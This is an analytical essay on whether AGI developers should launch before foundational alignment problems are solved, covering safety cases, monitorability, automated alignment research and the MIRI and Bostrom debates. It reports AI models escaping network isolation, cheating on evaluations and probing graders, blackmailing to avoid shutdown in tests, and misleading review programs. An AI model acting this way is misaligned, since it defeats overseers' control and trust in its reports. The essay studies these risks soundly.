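# Should an AGI developer launch while foundational safety problems remain unsolved?

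## What is being decided, and which problems are unsolved?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said for years that they mean to build AGI, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, competes with both. Whether such a system is beneficial depends a great deal on its alignment, which means how reliably it pursues what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and the more capable it is, the more damage it can do.

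Suppose a developer has built a working AGI. Staff have searched for dangerous behaviour and trained away what they found, but nobody can answer some of the questions on which confidence in its safety depends, such as what goals it has actually learned. These are the foundational problems. The developer can launch anyway, wait while researchers work on the problems, or abandon the project. If it waits, people go without whatever medicine and wealth the system would have brought them, and a less careful rival may finish its own system in the meantime. Abandoning the project gives up those benefits permanently and does not stop the rivals.

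In aviation or nuclear power, the developer would now produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described this standard as something to build towards, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes the same rigour hard to reach. There is also no agreed rule for deciding without a safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews every stage of risk management for the most advanced ("frontier") systems. It finds no stable scientific consensus and lists the deployment decision itself as an open problem.

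### Why launch is not a single moment

Launch here means giving a system enough freedom to act that a serious failure, inside the company or in public, could not be undone. This definition is more useful than the one most people would assume, the day the public gets access, but it makes the launch date much harder to determine. A system passes through training, then internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release), then public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for each stage.

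A model can do harm while it is still being trained. In reinforcement learning, a standard part of training, the model attempts tasks, often with a computer and software tools, and the process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. On 20 September 2026 a research model still in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to get round its network isolation and gain limited internet access, according to the company's account, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. A model can also be stolen during training, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, already exist, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic has set up highly restricted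 computing clusters to make theft harder, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Once staff start using the model in their own work, its permissions widen. At OpenAI, they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and the company accepts that this raises the risk, according to IT之家. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which staff had begun limited use of a model trained to work for long stretches on hard, open-ended problems. They saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user, then tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI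 restored access after judging everything they missed to be of low severity.

That step was reversible because the failures were small and people could see them, and it went roughly as one would hope.

Public release exposes a model to millions of users, some of whom want to do harm, and to situations that no tester imagined. Any flaw in the model is present in every copy. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still switch the service off, though it can't if it has published the weights. The point of no return may therefore come before release, when the company uses the system internally. For example, staff might set a far more capable system to write the training code for its successor and to maintain its own monitoring software. If the system is misaligned, it could copy its weights to an outside machine, weaken the monitor, or train the successor towards its own aims.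 The company might then cancel the public release and be no safer. All of this could happen before any customer used the product, and without outsiders knowing that there was a decision to object to.

Developers now accept part of this argument. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest capability threshold, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, according to Mathur.

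### Four foundational problems

**Stating what we want.** Developers convey their wishes through instructions, examples and scores, but each of these can differ from what they actually want. In tests published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity runs each. All five cheated, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut to the goal that goes outside what the task allows or breaks a stated rule. Some looked up answers online, and some probed the evaluation software. One test had a fault that made it impossible to solve. A person would probably have reported this, but one of the models ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026).

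As late as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether an AI could ever be made to understand human values. Language models seem to pick up a fair grasp of those values from the vast quantities of human writing they learn from, as the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. But a developer also needs the model to act on what it understands. In some of AISI's runs, the model reasoned about whether an action would count as cheating and then cheated.

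**Knowing what goals training produced.** Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes models as "grown, not built". Engineers do not write a model's goals into it. Training adjusts trillions of internal connections until the behaviour looks right, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A shop assistant who is polite in front of the manager may care about the customers or about the manager, and nobody can tell which until the manager leaves. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in language models. Models that had first learned from different documents about how an AI should behave could come out of identical alignment training with different values.

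Developers can look for a model's goals in its written reasoning or inside its network. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that its monitoring would help it understand a model's actual goals. Fortune (2026) pointed out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found the written reasoning is not always an accurate guide to those goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. Work on the network itself made real progress in 2026. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activation separately. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called this work important but thought people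 were more excited about it than the results justified. Caution seems right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is still a long way from knowing what the whole system would do if it had power.

**Supervising a system more able than its supervisors.** In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for well over a century. The original proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. No referee could have read the original, but none needed to because a computer could check it.

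Safety has no such checker. If a system gives its developers a design for its successor and a long argument that the design is safe, they must judge the argument themselves, and the system may be much better at constructing arguments than they are at finding flaws in them. AISI warned that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, and gave AI safety research as an example. Researchers study a small version of the problem by having weak AI models teach stronger ones, with the weak model in the human's place. Anthropic has had Claude look for effective ways to do this. The company concedes that measuring success in alignment research is enormously challenging, which makes it hard to know when this problem is solved.

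**The philosophical questions** would remain even if developers solved the other three problems. A system that does exactly what its developers intend still needs a way to decide cases their intentions don't cover. Suppose a government asks it to choose between two programmes. The first will certainly save 1,000 people alive today. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people who would otherwise die in some distant century. The second saves 10,000 lives on average, ten times as many as the first, but it will almost certainly save nobody. The right choice depends on two questions that philosophers disagree about: what is good (do people who do not yet exist count as much as those who do?) and how a rational agent should decide (should it follow the average when the chance is this small?).

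At present the disagreement does limited harm, since people with different answers run different institutions and can change their minds. A very powerful system that acted on one answer everywhere might settle the question for everyone. Some people hope to avoid this by keeping humans in charge, but that also requires a plan. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, argues that there is no good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, because the pressure to hand it control would be very strong and every known alternative looks worse in some way. People also disagree about whether anyone has to answer the philosophical questions before launch.

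### Where the science stands in late 2026

Some of the best evidence on whether good behaviour can be taught comes from Anthropic. Its "agentic misalignment" tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where it could serve its goal by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research, or framing somebody for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved 22 percent of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaves well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1 percent.

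They then tried training data that looked much less like the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on reasons seems to have carried over to new situations where training on examples alone had not.

The failures in this work matter at least as much as the successes to a developer deciding whether to launch. Training on cases that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved far more often than later models did. A developer therefore can't tell from a near-zero score alone whether a model is well behaved or has learned to pass the test. Kutasov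 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might go wrong and train on them all.

Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results. Some training carries over, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict which, so they have to try it and see. Unfortunately, nobody can safely run that test in the circumstances that matter most, where a system could do something irreversible.

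If training can't guarantee good behaviour, a developer has to be able to catch bad behaviour. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) divides this oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI expected the foundations of oversight to weaken without intervention. By December it had results from its own tests of frontier models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concluded that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states more broadly that "Alignment is not solved".

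One cause is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey sees this as a reason to hurry the development of methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Those methods may make up for some of the loss, but for now the reasoning of the most capable models is becoming the hardest to follow.

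### "Unsolved" does not mean "unsafe"

A launch could turn out well even though these problems are unsolved and nobody can show beforehand that it will. Medieval masons built stone vaults centuries before anyone could calculate the forces in them. Many of those vaults are still standing, though the choir vault at Beauvais collapsed in 1284. With a theory of those forces, the builders could have predicted which vaults would stand, but lacking one did not make any particular vault weak.

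Some well-informed people expect roughly that. Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety believing that current methods will be enough. Transformer reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, assuming no further progress on alignment. Anthropic has long treated the difficulty as an open question, with possibilities ranging from easy to extremely hard.

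Much of the optimism rests on iteration. Models have improved step by step, so developers can watch each one fail in small ways and correct the next, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes learning from successive deployments a core principle. But developers can learn from a failure only if they survive it, and launch, as defined here, is the step after which a serious failure cannot be undone. Lessons from weaker systems help with that step only to the extent that they carry over to a stronger system with more freedom, and researchers cannot yet predict how well they will.

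The decision requires an estimate of the catastrophe probability, usually written *p*, which is the chance that launching now leads to human extinction or an equally permanent loss. A list of unsolved problems does not provide this estimate, because it is consistent with a *p* of either 1 percent or 50 percent. But because the problems are unsolved, a developer who sincerely believes the lower figure cannot currently demonstrate it to someone who believes the higher one.

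## Can the problems be left until after launch?

A developer might accept that the foundational problems are unsolved and still plan to launch, either because it has a safety argument that looks good enough without the solutions or because it expects the system itself to find them. The main objections to both plans predate the technology. They come from a dispute in 2012 and 2013 about a small research charity, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

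MIRI wanted to build a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligence whose goals are reasonably in line with what people want. According to *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 meeting, MIRI's leading theorist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought that civilisation was not handling the problem and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". He accepted that the work did not have to happen at MIRI itself. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also at the meeting and doubted parts of the plan.

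### The airtight argument

The year before, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had explained why he would not recommend giving MIRI money. Karnofsky (2012) asked readers to suppose that MIRI had built an AGI vastly more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. In this scenario, MIRI believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky put the chance that switching the system on would lead to disaster above 90 percent.

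He admitted having no tight argument for this figure, but he listed several ways the plan could fail. The programmers might not translate their values correctly into the system's goals. Even if they did, the values themselves might lead to terrible outcomes. Or the goals might be fine but the system's picture of the world wrong, with the error emerging only after the system had made large changes to its surroundings. Engineers usually find mistakes like these by testing, which nobody could do here. Karnofsky wrote that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

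In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Yudkowsky agreed about the limits of testing. If every trial is a draw from the same barrel, he said, a thousand successes are good evidence about the next draw. But someone who runs a system 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world draws that last trial from a different barrel. A superintelligence would also face changes in many conditions that had never varied before. He concluded that safety had to come mainly from theory, and that reliance on theory was what worried Karnofsky.

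To illustrate the worry, Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography. Cryptographers publish proofs that a scheme is secure, but problems with these proofs often emerge later. Some contain mistakes, while others are valid but use a formal definition of "secure" that leaves out something that matters. These failures were still happening after decades of research on how to do such proofs, and Dai expected a proof of Friendliness to be much harder to get right.

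Computers can now help a great deal with mistakes in proofs, but proof checkers don't catch bad definitions. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, so it would confirm that a dangerous system was "safe" if the system met a poor definition of the word.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, conceded most of this. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), he added several more ways for a Friendly AI to go wrong, such as the chance that even the most careful researchers aren't clever enough. He argued that not trying would be worse, because someone would then almost certainly build an unfriendly AI. This is a good reason to do the research but a much weaker reason to switch the system on, at least for a team that is able to leave it off. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* pointed out that a failed attempt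 at Friendliness could turn out worse than no attempt, since the easiest way to build an evil AI is to aim for a good one and get a sign wrong.

### Wrong answers that look right

Dai returned to the subject in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Taking the "outside view" of a problem means forecasting from how similar problems turned out rather than from the details of the case. Yudkowsky himself had written that the outside view works better where problems resemble each other, people are too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. Dai thought this described philosophy well. Philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but they have almost never solved a significant problem so completely that they agreed it was settled. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, about 1,000 professional philosophers were asked thirty important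 questions, and opinion on the major ones typically split between 50–50 and 70–30.

A superintelligence's design would include many philosophical assumptions, some of them unintentional. A powerful enough system could make these assumptions permanent, so developers might not be able to correct mistakes in them after launch.

One reader objected that this record is misleading, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once they have solved it. Physics and biology grew out of questions that philosophers used to ask. Dai replied that the problems that left philosophy were generally ones where people could check a proposed answer by experiment or mathematical proof. The questions involved in designing a Friendly AI did not seem to be like that.

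Yudkowsky replied that he expected the real answers to hard philosophical questions to fit on "a page or less" once people had cleared up their confusions. He also didn't see other philosophers' failures as evidence about his own chances, because he thought they worked so differently from him. Dai answered that a short answer can still be very hard to find. For example, the answer to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science, is either yes or no. He added that the people who came up with utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory were not fools, yet they missed problems that others found later. Dai told Yudkowsky he feared "that you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly," not that MIRI would fail and waste its donors' money.

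Dai's argument in this exchange is stronger. Someone who has stopped noticing a confusion can feel as certain as someone who has resolved it, and Yudkowsky gave others no way to tell which he had done.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, rejected Dai and Yudkowsky's shared assumption that someone has to answer these questions before launch. In the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he argued that developers could aim for machines that pursue what we would have pursued if we had thought for longer, including machines that leave their owners in control and able to make further choices. People often achieve things they can't formally define. There are also usually many ways to reach a goal, and it would be surprising if they all required the same impossible step. He asked Dai for the best example of a philosophical problem that people must resolve before human-level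 AI arrives.

Dai said that he couldn't name just one because it depended on the design, but he offered "remain in control" as a candidate. An AGI will inevitably influence which options people have and which they choose, so it is unclear what it would mean for people to remain in control. For example, if an adviser drafts every option a minister sees, the minister may not really be making the decisions she signs.

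For most of the philosophical questions, though, Christiano's reply seems right. A system does not need to know how much future people count if it explains a choice between present and future lives, leaves that choice to people and accepts correction. But the developer must have good reason to believe that the system will behave this way when it has real power. It can't have that until it can both tell what goals training produced and supervise a system more able than its staff. The philosophical questions can wait until after launch only if the developer deals with those two problems first.

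### A team that can stop

Dai's post begins with a remark by the researcher Carl Shulman, who expected that, in the best case, a Friendly AI team would adopt very high standards of proof and recognise the limits of its ability, including its biases. One of the main reasons to keep the team small was to have people who could abandon a design they could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire".

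Dai asked why the team should aim for a standard it could foresee missing. But a team that expects to miss the standard has even more need to be able to stop. It is harder to say what kind of organisation would actually stop once it had a working AGI on its computers and years of effort behind it.

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017), Yudkowsky listed the qualities he would want in an AGI project and described several levels of performance for each. Two of these levels are enough to show how demanding he was.

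| Quality | Token performance | Adequate performance |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Power is not in the hands of people who oppose the very idea of alignment | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger. The board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the AI in case it tries to publish it |
| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery secret, at moderate cost to themselves | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
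| Operational security | Random people can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders do not openly favour dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders put avoiding the destruction of humanity ahead of other things that seem to them like good ideas |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants | A technical lead with a deep grasp of the problem has almost unlimited influence, and everyone expects alignment to be terrifically hard |
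| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The list makes more sense given that Yudkowsky expected the winning project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet use safely, even for a narrow protective task. During that year, anyone who stripped out the safeguards and ran the system at full power could destroy the world. Secrecy and security keep other people from getting a copy, a lead over competitors gives the project time to wait, and the right kind of command means that somebody can say no. By this standard, he thought no project in the world was worth joining.

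Yudkowsky's account of the alignment mindset is the least satisfactory part. In 2017 he believed that people who lack it usually can't recognise it in others, and that a new project would in practice have to trust him, his colleague Nate Soares or possibly Christiano. This leaves a board with no way to find out whether its own technical lead is good enough. Yudkowsky called the alignment mindset "the real killer" and admitted that he had no instructions that would work regardless of who followed them.

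Yudkowsky's plan had also changed by then. He now wanted the first AGI to be minimal, doing only the least dangerous work needed to prevent the next project from destroying the world. So he, too, had become willing to leave some of the philosophy, including questions about humanity's long-term future, until after a first launch, though he was no more relaxed about alignment.

### How likely is the safety argument to be wrong?

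Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had given the worry about airtight arguments a mathematical form several years before Karnofsky's post. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. They noticed that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of a disaster if their argument is sound. The argument might have a flaw, and then the calculation reveals very little. The full probability has two parts:

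P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". To see how this works, suppose that a developer's safety case puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000. Reviewers find no mistakes in it. They nevertheless think that an argument of this type has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but they give

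0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00009 + 0.02 ≈ 0.02

which is about 2 percent, or 200 times the figure in the safety case.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the second term. If the developer improved the system until the risk calculated in the safety case was 1 in 100,000, the total would still be about 2 percent. If further checking reduced the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 1 percent, the total would fall to about 0.2 percent. A developer in this position should therefore spend its time looking for flaws in the safety case, since lowering the calculated risk further would barely change the total.

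Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often serious arguments are wrong. One estimate was that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription. High stakes don't prevent mistakes either. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but they left out the contribution of one type of lithium from their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

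The collider at Brookhaven in the United States had a safety report too. Part of its argument was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth and Moon are still here. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap. Even in a universe where such collisions usually destroy planets, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so our survival is poor evidence that the collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

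A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument fails. For a collider, most physicists would choose a very low number, since there was little reason to expect a catastrophe. The chance seems higher for an AGI, because its training may have given it goals that nobody intended, and today's models already break rules when this helps them finish a task. The 20 percent in the example could easily be too high or too low, but an estimate as low as one in a million would need a good argument to support it.

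This reasoning doesn't forbid everything that carries some conceivable risk. Nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for it to do so, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out for a launch, because people can describe in some detail how it would lead to disaster.

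The formula can also be used to check Karnofsky's figure of 90 percent. If a sound argument leaves almost no risk, the total risk can't be larger than the chance that the argument has a flaw. For the risk to be 90 percent, an argument checked by 100 brilliant people would have to be flawed at least nine times in ten, and nearly every flaw would have to be fatal. This is possible, since one of the collider analyses had about 30 steps, and if each step independently had a 7.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 90 percent. But 7.5 percent is high for a step that so many able people have checked, and Karnofsky gave no reason for choosing such a high number. He didn't really need one that high, because much milder assumptions produced a 2 percent chance of disaster in the example above, and few people would board an aeroplane that had a 2 percent chance of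 crashing.

A developer can reduce the second term by adding independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent. The physicists who studied whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes did something similar. They gave three arguments, each of which mattered only if the earlier ones were wrong. A second argument adds very little if it rests on the same mistaken assumption as the first.

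### Having the system solve the rest

Karnofsky had an alternative to the airtight argument. He thought an AGI could work as a "tool", like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. People could ask such a system for help with Friendliness, and its answers might make all the earlier theory unnecessary.

A reply in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that making a tool safe isn't much easier than making an agent safe, even though a tool sounds safer in English. A system administrator in the same discussion said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably, he gave them the power to act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have done much the same. They started with chatbots that answered questions and now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

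The modern version of the plan accepts that the systems will be agents. The developer builds an AGI about as capable as the best human experts, which then does the research needed to make its more powerful successors safe. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, one of the more careful accounts of how this could work, uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing risks from other AI projects, and making strategic decisions. Humans would still make the choices that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run. This is close to what Christiano had in mind.

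The first system could be imperfect. If it is honest, wise and competent enough, it will make the next one slightly more so, and the next one will do the same. Redwood calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but accepts that reaching it may be very hard. It tentatively estimates that, given a good start, the AIs would have a more than 90 percent chance of managing the risks successfully, even with only about a month's lead over other projects.

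The main difficulty is that Redwood's 90 percent chance of a good outcome depends on a good start. Redwood mostly assumes that the first systems are not scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who use them. It also sets aside the possibility that a system behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested. A developer has to include those risks in its own estimate. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its system is a good enough starting point, the chance of a good outcome falls to 63 percent, plus whatever chance there is of a good outcome from a bad start. Redwood says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that it would be much better to buy more time. It recommends rushed deference only for developers who can't.

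Some of the direct evidence now available on how well AI systems do this research is impressive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, five instances of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature and proposed training methods, each of which got about half an hour of training on a single chip. A separate program then scored the results on test questions the instances never saw. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the gains carried over to larger models.

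For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Giving the AIs a human idea to start from did not help them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the humans could not see their results and try again, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Still, the AIs cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so a developer could afford many attempts.

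Another experiment is closer to the plan itself because a weaker system has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The early version then scored 65 percent on an audit of its behaviour. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

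Chen and colleagues also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, as human researchers sometimes do. In eight cases the AI tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals, for example by disguising a plan that broke the rules. No such method made it into the reported results. But a scheming system would try harder to avoid detection than these did.

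People already knew how to measure all ten problems, but they don't know how to measure the foundational ones. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that an automated researcher has no test to work against when a failure is new or so rare that nobody has built one. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Dai raised a similar concern about "illegible problems", his term for crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed.

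An AI that does safety research could also make matters worse without any bad intentions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI assume for the sake of argument that the AIs are not scheming, but still expect automating alignment research to produce safety assessments that are convincing and wrong. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. The AIs may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers aren't used to looking for.

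Suppose an AI produces ten papers, each of which suggests that its successor is safe. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but the same model wrote all of these, and they may share an assumption about how AI systems work that nobody has questioned. In that case, a reviewer who treats them as ten separate arguments will be far too confident, even if each paper is correct on its own terms. In most sciences somebody would eventually discover the error, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment the discovery might come only after a misaligned system is loose. Karnofsky described the same missing feedback loop fourteen years earlier, before AIs were writing the arguments.

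In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well current models judge safety research when no test provides the answer. They asked models to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. They used only pairs to which experienced safety researchers had given clearly different scores after discussing the proposals with a colleague. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' verdict 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 percent of the time.

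These results are only suggestive. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, when the two proposals answered different research questions. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and complained that the models had not had much chance to think either. Agreeing with researchers doesn't make a model right, and the researchers often disagreed among themselves. Their estimated agreement was just 53 percent before they discussed the proposals.

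Even so, a model's other abilities do not seem to predict its score. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Skill at tasks where a computer can check the answer is therefore a poor reason to trust a system to decide which safety research matters.

A developer can still accept the help. Redwood Research distinguishes full deference from using AI systems under control, where the developer takes precautions as if the system might be scheming and people keep the work that they can't safely delegate. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiments worked roughly under control, with monitors reading their code and the final test data out of their reach. Full deference removes those protections, and people may be unable to recover if the system turns out to be badly misaligned.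 Full deference is therefore a launch in the sense used here, and the developer would need to know beforehand that the system was honest and that its judgement was good where nobody could check it. The research that AI systems have so far shown they can do well doesn't require full deference, so a developer can use them for it before launch, which should shorten the wait.

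## How much risk would be worth taking for people alive today?

AI systems that help with safety research may shorten the wait, but about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them if it had arrived in time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out how much risk this could justify, and makes the fullest case so far for launching while the danger is still serious. The paper surprised many readers because he was known for warning about human extinction and had argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

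Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people, so on that view extinction would be a much greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds matter morally or whether we live in a simulation. In the comments on the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing.

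Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but will certainly die without an operation, and may gain many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon, at the risk of dying in the meantime.

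### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person would live about 40 more years, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People that age have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and at that rate the average life would last about 1,400 years.

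If the launch fails, everyone dies at once and gains nothing. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which means

*p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

Launching raises life expectancy until *p*, the catastrophe probability, reaches about 97 percent.

The threshold is this high mostly because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good. Bostrom admits that he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

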